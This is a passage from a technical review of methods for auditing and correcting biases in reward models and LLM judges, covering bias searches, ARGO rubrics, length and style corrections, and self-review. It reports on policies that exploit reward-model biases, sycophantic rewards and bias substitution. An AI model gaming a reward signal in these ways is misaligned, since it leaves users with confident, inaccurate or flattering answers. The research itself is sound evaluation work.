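The condition J(A) < 0.5 makes the judge the standard of quality, so the search cannot find a bias that the judge shares. The closed judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, for example, preferred sycophantic responses far more often than people did. With one of those judges, sycophancy would have a J(A) well above 0.5, so the search would tend to discard it, and a human check at the end can't recover a bias that has been discarded.

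The opposite error is also possible. One of the 17 candidates was a suggestion that a conspiracy believer see a mental health professional "if the topic is causing distress". Some people would call that good practice, others condescending. The statistics can show that two models disagree about such a feature, but not which of them is right. Wang and colleagues point out that the method works for any two models, even if neither is better.

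A safer procedure is to have people compare pairs for the features with the highest R(A), regardless of what the judge prefers. This is practical for a dozen features, but not for all 320. A second judge from another company would also help, as long as the two don't share a bias.

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests possible biases against known correct answers instead of relying on a judge. It audits generative judges, which return a verdict and an explanation. A helper model adds features that trigger known biases to the worse response in each pair, and the judge chooses a response and explains why. When the judge chooses wrongly, it has to explain its reasoning further, and the helper searches that explanation for new biases. The explanations may not be the real reasons for the verdicts, but they only need to suggest biases to test. To test one, the helper adds the relevant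 feature to the wrong answers in JudgeBench, whose pairs have objectively correct answers, and *BiasScope* checks whether the judge makes more errors.

The method flagged between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open-weight judges. Some are probably false, because the method keeps any feature that raises the error rate at all, and a harmless edit could do that about half the time by chance. An auditor who uses the method should add a significance test and check the results on new pairs. Lai and colleagues did not run the search on closed models because it would have cost too much.

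*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a model to suggest better features. Given two scored responses, the model proposes features that might explain the difference in score. The team adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A feature succeeds if the first score rises and the second falls, and the team trains the explainer on both successes and failures. For one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's suggestions succeeded, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, 25% would succeed by chance, so even the trained explainer gives many wrong explanations.

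This approach used 50 response pairs to find six possible biases in RM-Mistral-7B, including restating the user's details and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges. GPT-5.5 helped decide which features counted as biases, so the method relies on another model's standards.

### ARGO: turning a reward model into a rubric

Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI try to describe all of a reward model's preferences at once. Their method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), searches for a rubric that makes a generative judge choose as the reward model does. The judge itself stays the same throughout. If p is the probability that the reward model prefers the first response in a pair, and q is the judge's probability when it uses the rubric, ARGO minimizes the average of

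$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the reward model gives the first response a probability of 0.82. The divergence is zero if the judge also assigns 0.82, 0.22 if it is undecided at 0.5, and 0.97 if it assigns 0.18. On a close pair, where the reward model gives 0.55 and the judge 0.45, the divergence is only 0.02. The best rubric therefore avoids confident contradictions of the reward model, and disagreements on close pairs hardly matter.

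The search uses reinforcement learning, with a language model as the policy that writes the rubrics:

1. The policy writes a batch of candidate rubrics.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of response pairs, and its agreement with the reward model becomes the rubric's score.
3. An update makes high-scoring rubrics more likely.
4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the policy's prompt to reflect what worked.

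The reward model scores the response pairs once, at the start. Every later step in this loop runs only the policy and the judge.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on data from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (Population A) and the other on data from experts who know OpenAI's policies better (Population B). A top rubric for Population A put relevance and concrete deliverables ahead of accuracy, calling deliverables "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also listed a preference for accepting the user's premise and a penalty for refusing to guess. The researchers consider this mildly sycophantic and warn that training on such a signal could produce a model that confidently makes things up.

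The rubric for Population B favoured short, direct answers. It penalized invented details and false claims of action, such as saying an email had been sent. However, the two groups saw different prompts and responses, so differences in what people wanted don't fully explain the contrast.

ARGO also worked on a web-page reward model trained on human ratings of appearance. The rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons because it looked better.

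For Population A, the team also compared rubrics trained on the reward model's choices, which reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, with rubrics trained on the users' original choices, which reached about 64%. The team attributes the gap to the reward model smoothing out noise in individual choices, which leaves a more regular pattern to describe. They don't state which labels they used to test the second group. If the test labels came from the reward model, that group had been trained for a different target, and if they came from the users, noise in the labels would have limited its accuracy. Either way, an auditor who wants to describe a scorer should train rubrics on the scorer's own choices.

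### What a rubric leaves unexplained

At 76% accuracy, the rubric and the reward model disagree on about one pair in four. Some of these pairs are probably near-ties, but others may reflect serious biases.

The search might never include a rare bias, because describing a preference that decides 1% of pairs can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point. A policy trained against the reward model could still learn to exploit that bias in every response. ARGO also writes a single rubric for each domain, which obscures preferences that apply only to some kinds of prompt.

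The judge's own biases can hide the same biases in the reward model. If the judge already favours long responses, it can reproduce the reward model's length bias using a rubric that doesn't mention length. A feature's absence from the rubric is therefore poor evidence that the reward model ignores it. An auditor can measure how much of the agreement comes from the judge itself by running it without a rubric. If the judge alone agrees with the reward model on 70% of pairs, and adding the rubric raises that to 76%, the rubric accounts for only six percentage points.

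To look for the missing biases, an auditor can collect the pairs where the reward model was most confident but the judge chose the other response, ask a language model what the reward model's choices have in common, and test its suggestions with matched pairs. The rubric's statements need the same test, because several different rubrics may fit the data about equally well.

A written rubric also looks easy to repair. Someone could delete the line about accepting the user's premise, then train a policy against the judge instead of the reward model. Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether this would produce a better policy. The judge might still favour accepting the premise after the line is deleted, or another line, such as one about a warm and confident tone, might reward much the same behaviour. The policy might also exploit new faults in the judge. They call for experiments that edit a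 rubric, train against it and measure the resulting model, but report none.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Running a scalar reward model takes so little compute that researchers can score every possible answer if the answers are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open-weight reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the response. That took about 128,000 scores for each model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each one built on Gemma.

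Two models from the same developer ranked words very differently. The one built on Gemma scored words such as "love" and "wonder" highest, while the one built on Llama put "freedom" first. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that the models learned to penalize the words themselves because they appear mostly in rejected training examples.

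They then compared the models' rankings with those from a website where people vote on which of two things is better. Among more than 7,000 items, "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking and about 6,600th on average in the models' rankings. The site's users aren't a representative sample, but the gap is very large. Many of the models also scored common words higher than rare ones, and some still did after the team allowed for how positive the words were.

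The method finds biases that no one would think to ask about, but it only works for one-word answers, and a word's score by itself may be a poor guide to its effect in a paragraph. The optimization method used for longer answers needs the model's gradients, and therefore its weights.

An outsider can make fewer calls to a reward model by scoring a list of words instead of a whole vocabulary. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used word lists from psychology and 54 versions of the prompt. Reward models built on Llama favoured words about achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference remained when the team trained new reward models on the same preference data, so it came from the underlying language models, and inspecting the reward models' training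 data would not have revealed it.

### Summarizing preference data

Other methods need only a table of responses and the scorer's choices between them, and they describe the pattern in those choices in words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns pairwise preferences into written principles, and *Auto-Rubric* (2025) extracts criteria from individual pairs, then compresses them into a small set.

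In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For each pair of responses, they subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder to break these differences into 32 features, with about four active in each pair. A language model names each feature after being shown five pairs in which the feature is strong. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

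On average, these features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting the same choices. In data from LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, and Markdown formatting raised it by 19. The team studied mostly human choices, but the same procedure should work on a closed judge's verdicts.

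The results are correlations, so an auditor still has to confirm them with matched pairs. Embeddings also carry little information about whether an answer is correct, so the team left out mathematics and coding questions. The method can't detect a feature that never differs between the two responses in a pair.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) instead ask a language model for plausible reasons to choose each option, then condense the reasons into a short list of dimensions. For chatbot responses, 15 dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14% to 17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. Much of the remaining variation may have no effect on preferences, but a list of sensible reasons is still unlikely to include a bias such as a preference for triple spaces.

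### Choosing a method

The call counts in the table are for the closed model under audit. The count for the evolutionary search assumes the settings Wang and colleagues used, with one response per prompt.

| Method | What the closed model must return | Calls to the closed model | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary of preference data | Verdicts or scores | One per pair or response, or none if there are enough old verdicts | Correlations only |
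| ARGO | Scores or probabilities, though verdicts would do | One per pair or response | Rare biases |
| Evolutionary search | Scores, or verdicts with more pairs | About 11,000 rewrites per topic | Biases the second judge shares |
| BiasScope | Verdicts and explanations | Several hundred per candidate feature | Tasks without a correct answer |
| One-word answers | Scores | About 14,000 for 263 words and 54 prompts | Anything longer than a word |

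Scores are more useful than verdicts mainly because users can reuse them. Scoring eight responses to one prompt takes eight calls and gives 28 pairs to compare. A pairwise judge needs 28 calls to cover the same pairs, or 56 if it judges each pair in both orders. The difference is smaller when testing a single feature. If the score gaps follow a bell curve and the effect is modest, a user who sees only which response won needs about 1.6 times as many pairs as one who sees the scores. Verdicts alone are impractical for scoring one-word answers, because ranking thousands of words takes too many comparisons.

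An auditor with only a few hundred calls will usually do better to test one or two likely biases with matched pairs, or to summarize verdicts the judge has already given. A few thousand calls are enough to score one varied set of responses and use the results for both a summary and a rubric. ARGO also requires the resources to run reinforcement learning, so a small team may prefer one of the simpler ways to extract criteria.

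The evolutionary search makes sense if the auditor can make tens of thousands of calls, and it should start with the topics where the rubric and the closed model disagree most. At the earlier estimate of 5.6 cents per comparison, 11,000 comparisons with a closed pairwise judge would cost about $620 per topic, or twice that if each pair is judged in both orders. The auditor should also set aside part of the budget to test the results on new prompts. Testing ten candidates on 400 pairs each would take another 8,000 calls, whether the model scores each response separately or compares each pair in both orders.

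## Correcting scores after the model has given them

A user who can't edit a reward model can still estimate how many points a response gained from a measurable feature, such as its length, and subtract them. This number is hard to estimate because longer responses may also be better.

### Subtracting the effect of length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a score is the sum of two parts:

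$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(c(x))$$

Here x is a prompt and response, c(x) is a measurable feature such as length, b is the bias, which depends only on that feature, and r* is the score without the bias. The corrected score gap between two responses is the original gap minus the difference in their biases.

Suppose the estimated effect of length is 0.4 points per 100 words. Response A has 400 words and scores 3.1, and response B has 150 words and scores 2.4, so A leads by 0.7. But A is 250 words longer, which accounts for 1.0 points, so B leads by 0.3 after the correction. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a person prefers A drops from 67% to 43%.

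The user has to estimate b from a batch of scored responses, without human labels. The simpler of the team's two methods, local averaging, takes the average score of all responses of about the same length. If responses of about 400 words average 2.9 and those of about 150 words average 1.9, the difference is the 1.0 points in the example. The result depends on the range of lengths averaged together, because a narrow range may include too few responses and a wide one blurs real differences between lengths.

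The other method, local regression, is less sensitive to that choice. It handles each response as follows:

1. Take the responses closest to it in length, for example the nearest third of the batch.
2. Weight them by closeness, from 1 at the same length to 0 at the edge of the window. A response halfway to the edge gets 0.67.
3. Fit a straight line to their scores and read off its value at the response's own length.
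4. Repeat the fit a few times with less weight on scores far from the line, so that a few odd scores don't bend it.
5. Subtract the final value from the response's score.

This procedure, which common statistics software includes under the name LOWESS, corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. Both methods assume there are enough responses at each length and that the bias changes gradually with length. They also assume that better responses are not, on average, longer or shorter than worse ones, an assumption that is much harder to defend.

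Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Local regression raised the average benchmark score by about 2.9 points, and no model lost more than about one point. The average absolute correlation between the reward a response received and its length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty per character reduced it only to 0.21, partly because reward models use different scales, so the same penalty can be trivial for one model and severe for another.

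Some of the gain probably comes from the benchmark, RewardBench, where always choosing the shorter response gives 60% accuracy overall and 90% on the hard chat questions. Almost any push towards short responses therefore looks like an improvement. The team also tried multiplying the correction by a constant. A constant of 1.4 worked best, which means subtracting more than the estimated bias.

The team then trained two policies, each with two reward models, using corrected scores to pick the preferred and rejected responses. Compared with training on the original scores, average response length fell by 15% to 24%, and the length-controlled win rate rose by 7 to 10 points. That win rate uses a similar length correction, so it could share some of the method's errors.

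### Correcting a pairwise judge

For a pairwise judge, a logistic regression on the verdicts can estimate how much each feature changes the odds of winning. The best-known example is a correction to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, model the log odds that model m beats baseline b on instruction x as

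$$(\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The first term is the difference in general strength. The second is the effect of length, where ℓ is the length of an answer and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off, so doubling a large difference adds little. The third term accounts for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline.

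After fitting the regression, the team sets the length term to zero and converts the remaining terms back into a win rate. Suppose a model wins 75% of comparisons, which is a log odds of 1.1, and length contributes 0.7 of that. The corrected log odds are 0.4, or a win rate of about 60%.

The correction made it much harder to game the benchmark by changing the length of answers. One GPT-4 model's raw win rate was 22.9% when its prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for detail. The corrected win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models, however, the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

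Someone who knows about the correction can exploit it by cutting a model's weak answers to a few characters and leaving the strong ones unchanged. The short answers all lose, and the regression attributes the losses to their length. This raised the win rate of one set of GPT-4 answers from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalize large length coefficients, which lowered the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the original.

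*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) applied a similar regression to Chatbot Arena's human votes, adding terms for length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each term uses the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one. With these controls, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A user can run the same regression on a closed judge's verdicts, with an extra term for the order of the answers.

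Style control has since become routine. The leaderboard, now called Arena, runs on LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, an open-source package that can include style features in the fit. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes style control in the method for another leaderboard. Researchers still report length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, as Fein and colleagues did in 2026.

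Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two terms added in May 2026 for votes collected in the middle of ordinary chats. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. In August 2025 the site removed a correction from its search leaderboard, returning it to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on chat. Users should likewise check a correction before applying it to a different kind of task.

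### When longer answers really are better

If longer answers tend to be better, the estimated effect of length includes some real quality, and the correction removes that quality along with the bias. In the example with responses A and B, suppose that 0.25 of the 0.4 points per 100 words reflects useful content and only 0.15 is bias. The right correction for 250 words is then about 0.38 points, and A should still win by about 0.32. Subtracting the full 1.0 also removes about 0.62 points of quality, so B wins even though it is the worse response.

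Collecting more verdicts doesn't solve the problem. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* gives a short proof for comparisons in which each response has its own quality θ and a feature x with effect c. The verdicts depend only on the sum θ + cx. Adding δx to every response's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves that sum unchanged:

$$(\theta + \delta x) + (c - \delta)x = \theta + cx$$

Any value of c therefore fits the verdicts equally well. The paper confirms this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, where even 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about c. Bayesian software will still print an estimate, but that estimate usually depends on an assumption that quality and length are unrelated.

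The leaderboard regressions avoid this problem because they give each model a single strength, while the length of its answers varies. But they still have to assume that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. LMSYS acknowledges that this can be false, since a step-by-step explanation may make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

Even a moderate violation of the assumption can make a correction harmful. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and the feature reached a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup. It helped on LLMBar, where many of the worse answers are superficially appealing, but hurt on SummEval and Nectar.

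The benefit of correction also depends on the judge. The paper tested fifteen judges on finding the five best of 30 answers. For five cheap judges that favoured elaborate wording, the correction raised the share of the best answers they found by 20 to 32 percentage points. The strongest judges had little bias to correct, and for a simulated judge with no bias, the correction lowered the share from 86% to 79%. It is therefore worth confirming the bias with matched pairs before correcting scores.

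Matched pairs can also show how large the correction should be, because any score difference between a short and a long version of the same content is bias. This estimate may be much smaller than one from existing responses, as Reber and colleagues found when they rewrote each response twice. But the rewrites should resemble the padding that occurs in practice, because the bias can depend on the kind of padding. GPT-4o-mini preferred answers with empty but authoritative-sounding elaboration in every test pair, but it penalized obvious filler.

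If answers are objectively right or wrong, the user can estimate the effect of length on scores separately for right and wrong answers. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) does this for a model whose scores indicate whether an answer is correct. Subtracting the length trend within each group preserves the gap between the groups' scores. However, the chance that a random correct answer outscored a random incorrect one fell slightly, from 0.959 to 0.941.

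For open-ended tasks, a user with some human judgments can model how the judge's verdicts differ from people's, instead of modeling the judge's verdicts alone. A feature that affects both equally then needs no correction. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) started with 47 features, including word count, fluency and creativity, and found that people rewarded creative and engaging responses more than AI judges did.

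Even ten human-labelled items can help a user decide whether to correct a judge's scores. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proposes applying a correction only if it improves agreement with a small set of such items. With at least ten items, using this rule never led to a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, but the sample was only varied enough to show that the error rate is below about 6%.

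### Correcting across prompts and within one prompt

Best-of-N sampling compares responses to the same prompt, but Huang and colleagues fitted their correction to responses from many prompts. Fein and colleagues tested whether the correction still worked for best-of-N. They used a small Llama model to write 64 responses to each prompt, fitted the correction on one set of prompts, and tested it on another. The table gives averages over five reward models, and correlations are absolute values. The internal edit is the probe method from "Why editing a reward model requires its weights".

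| Measure | Original scores | Correction by Huang and colleagues | Internal edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval: correlation with length, all prompts together | 0.316 | 0.037 | – |
| AlpacaEval: correlation within each prompt | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| AlpacaEval: length-controlled win rate of the chosen responses | – | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| School mathematics: correlation within each prompt | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
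| School mathematics: accuracy of the chosen responses | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

The correction removed most of the correlation across prompts, as intended, but slightly increased the correlation within each prompt. The win rates are for responses chosen using the corrected scores against those chosen using the original scores, so 49.7% means no improvement. The loss of accuracy in mathematics is weak evidence against the correction, because nearly all of it comes from one reward model, whose accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

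The correction's effect differed by model. On the mathematics questions, it worked for the old DeBERTa model, reducing its within-prompt correlation with length from 0.297 to 0.015. The four newer models had almost no length preference beforehand (−0.024 to 0.030), and the correction made them favor long answers (0.074 to 0.146). On AlpacaEval, the same four ended up favoring short answers (−0.065 to −0.228).

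Differences between prompts are a likely cause. Suppose answers to easy questions have about 100 words and score about 3, while answers to hard questions have about 300 words and score about 1. Length has no effect among answers to the same question, but when all the answers are pooled, the score appears to fall by one point for every extra 100 words. The correction adds that point back, and best-of-N then picks the longest answer to every question. If prompts that call for long answers happen to get high scores, the correction favors short answers instead. Such patterns may have nothing to do with quality, because the zero point of the scores can differ between prompts.

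A user can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting. For a linear effect, the slope is then

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\sum (\ell - \bar{\ell}_x)(r - \bar{r}_x)}{\sum (\ell - \bar{\ell}_x)^2}$$

where the bars are averages over the responses to prompt x, and the sums cover all responses to all prompts. In the example of easy and hard questions, this slope would be zero. The method needs at least two responses per prompt, and many prompts. A correlation estimated from 64 responses to a single prompt has a standard error of about 0.13, larger than the average correlations in the table, so fitting each prompt separately would mostly fit noise. It is more practical to fit one slope for each type of prompt. But this only removes differences between prompts, and the longer of two answers to the same question may still be the better one.

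### Correcting several features at once

Long answers tend to have more lists and headings, so correcting for one of these features partly corrects for the others. LMSYS's regressions show this overlap. A larger coefficient means that a feature has a stronger effect on votes.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
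| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

The four features should go into one regression, because fitting length and formatting separately and subtracting both results counts their overlap twice. Most of the apparent effect of lists disappears once length is in the regression. For an answer one unit ahead on all four features, the separate corrections add up to 0.478, while the joint correction is 0.323.

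Local regression works less well with several features because it has to find responses that are similar in all of them. Huang and colleagues gained 2.6 points on RewardBench when they corrected length and formatting together, less than the 2.9 they gained from correcting length alone. They suggest that the smaller gain may be due to overlap between the features, or to their method giving both equal importance when it measured similarity.

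Other methods correct scores for groups of comparisons instead of adjusting for individual features. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as a group of comparisons in which the judge's probabilities are wrong. For example, a judge may be too confident when one of the answers comes from its own model family. The method adjusts the probabilities for many groups at once, and it reduced errors even in groups that nobody had specified. Since the aim is to predict human choices, the user needs a sample of those choices for calibration.

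### Signs of overcorrection

An overcorrected scorer has the opposite bias or is less able to recognise quality. Two warning signs are a correlation between score and length that changes sign within prompts, as with the newer reward models on AlpacaEval, and a corrected win rate on matched pairs that falls below the human win rate. Zero correlation is not always the right target, because people may have good reason to prefer longer answers to some prompts.

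Training a policy on corrected scores can reveal overcorrection that a fixed set of responses does not. *Unlocking the Critic* trained policies with four strengths of length correction, including none. The original scores favoured short answers, and without correction the policy's responses became 35% shorter. As the correction got stronger, responses became 4% shorter, then 13% longer, then 34% longer at full strength. The full correction had removed the measured length trend among right answers and among wrong answers, but it moved the policy about as far from its original length as no correction did.

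A policy may also shift to a different bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty for each token. The penalty shortened the responses, but it also made them more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a test that used only those would have missed the drop. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

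Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can separate a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers quality, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response in the set. This is because the policy will write responses outside the set, and the correction may behave differently on them. They reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend testing a correction with at least two policies, through training or best-of-N, and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

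With the best-of-N version, someone using a closed reward model can test several correction strengths while scoring each response only once. After scoring 64 responses to each prompt, the user can apply no correction, half the correction and the full correction to the same scores. People can then compare the responses selected at each strength.

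## Steering a judge with instructions, helper models and panels

The corrections in the last section adjust a judge's scores or verdicts after it gives them. A generative judge also follows instructions, so a user can try to influence its verdict beforehand. Strong judges still need correction, since Zhou and colleagues found that they had several of the biases tested. The section "Training against a judge that cannot be edited" covers combinations of scalar reward models.

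### Warnings and self-review

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of alerting a judge to a bias. In bias-aware prompting, the instructions describe the bias before the judge decides. In self-review, which takes two calls in total, the judge first gives an ordinary verdict, then critiques it for signs of the named bias and decides again using the critique.

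The team used 500 examples for each of seven biases. To test authority bias, for instance, they had a language model add invented citations to false answers and leave the true ones unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, except for position bias, where it gives the percentage that stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Each cell lists the results for the standard prompt, the warning and self-review, in that order.

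| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Position | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |
| Bandwagon | 95.4 / 96.8 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 89.0 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 95.8 / 96.2 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 86.0 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 |
| Authority | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
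| Confidence | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |

Self-review improved 20 of the 21 results. The warning improved 13 and lowered seven, though never by more than two points.

Authority bias is the exception, because the warning worked better than self-review for all three judges. Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of these examples wrong with the standard prompt. The warning fixed 62 of them and self-review only 28. In its critique, the judge typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still defended its verdict as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The warning, given before the judge reached a verdict, instructed it to discount citations.

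Users often don't know which bias to name. When the critique prompt asked only about "any systematic bias", Claude's verbosity result rose from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the prompt named the bias. For position and sentiment, the general critique did about as well as the specific one.

### An external bias detector

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, doubt that judges can reflect on their own biases well enough, so they train a second model to do it. Their Reasoning-based Bias Detector only reads and writes text, which means it works with closed judges:

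1. The judge gives a verdict.
2. The detector reads the question, the answers, the verdict, the judge's name and definitions of four biases. It reasons about the case and ends with "yes" or "no".
3. If it says "no", the verdict stands. If it says "yes", the judge reads the detector's reasoning and decides again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the detector finds no bias or reaches a set limit.

To make the training data, the team gave judges two versions of each question, an ordinary one and one altered to trigger a bias. The team counted a verdict as biased if the judge was right on the ordinary version and wrong on the altered one. A larger reasoning model then explained each case, and the team kept about 1,670 explanations that reached the right conclusion.

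The tests paired detectors of four sizes with eight judges, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. The table gives the average gains, in percentage points, from the 8-billion-parameter detector. Consistency here means that the judge is right on both versions of a question.

| Bias | Gain in accuracy | Gain in consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | 37.2 | 26.2 |
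| Position | – | 7.2 |
| Bandwagon | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| Sentiment | 8.5 | 5.9 |

The detector's reasoning helped GPT-4o more than its yes-or-no answer did. On the verbosity test, GPT-4o was right 71.6% of the time alone, 76.4% with only the detector's answer, and 91.2% with its reasoning. The detector added about 6.6 seconds and a quarter of a cent per example.

The verbosity gain is probably inflated. The right answer in that test was a bare number, about two tokens long, and the wrong one was a worked solution of about 139 tokens, so always choosing the shorter answer would score 100%. With the detector's help, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 20.2% to 92.0% on the altered questions, but it was right on both versions only 44.0% of the time. On another 48% of the questions, it was right on the altered version but wrong on the ordinary one, so the detector must have given it either the solution or a preference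 for short answers.

The detector also transferred poorly. When Yin and colleagues used it with their newer judges, it helped with authority bias but lowered five of the nine results on the three biases absent from its training. It made all three judges less consistent when the answers were swapped, although its training had covered position bias. Gemma 4's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

### Why studies disagree about self-correction

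Yang and colleagues conclude that instructions barely help, while Yin and colleagues conclude that judges can debias themselves. The two teams used the same test sets for four biases, and their results on these sets are closer than their conclusions. Both found that warning a judge about verbosity bias has almost no effect on it. In the earlier study, telling Llama-3.1-70B to avoid verbosity bias raised its accuracy from 56.2% to 57.6%. In the later one, a warning changed the three judges' verbosity results by between −1.0 and +1.2 points.

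The later study's good results come mostly from conditions the earlier one did not test. Its warnings helped most with authority bias, which Yang and colleagues did not include. Its improvements on verbosity bias came from self-review, while their prompting baseline had no second pass. The later study's judges were also newer and reasoned by default.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* seems to provide evidence against including the first verdict in any second pass. On an industrial classification task, an earlier wrong label in the prompt blocked 48% of error corrections and turned 10% of correct judgments into the wrong label. On a numerical task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to disregard the earlier score reduced the overall effect. But that study presented the earlier score as background information and did not ask the judge to criticize it. Yin and colleagues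 did ask for a critique, and describing the verdict as the judge's own or another model's made almost no difference. Users should therefore ask explicitly for a critique if they want self-review, and leave out the first verdict if they want an independent second opinion.

Neither study shows that the judges became fairer. In every test except the one for position bias, the misleading feature always favoured the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would get a perfect score on authority bias, but would fail every question where the correct answer had the citation. Suppose a warning raises accuracy from 79% to 91% when the wrong answer has the citation, but lowers it from 95% to 80% when the correct answer does. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy falls from 87% to 85.5%. A user can check for such a drop by attaching the feature to the better answer in half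 the test pairs.

### Rubrics and reasoning before the verdict

A more detailed rubric may reduce the influence of irrelevant features on a judge's verdict. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, comparing rubrics with other additions to the prompt and with reasoning before the verdict. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model. Overall accuracy is the unweighted average across the benchmark's four categories, and computation is relative to the baseline.

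| Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on safety | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 79.1% | 84.2% | 1.0 |
| Combining several attempts | 80.0% | 84.5% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 83.6% | 91.7% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 95.3% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 85.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 89.7% | 87.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning worked best overall and made verdicts more stable. When another model padded the worse response, the judge's consistency was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without it. Many current judges already reason by default, so their users have less to gain from adding it.

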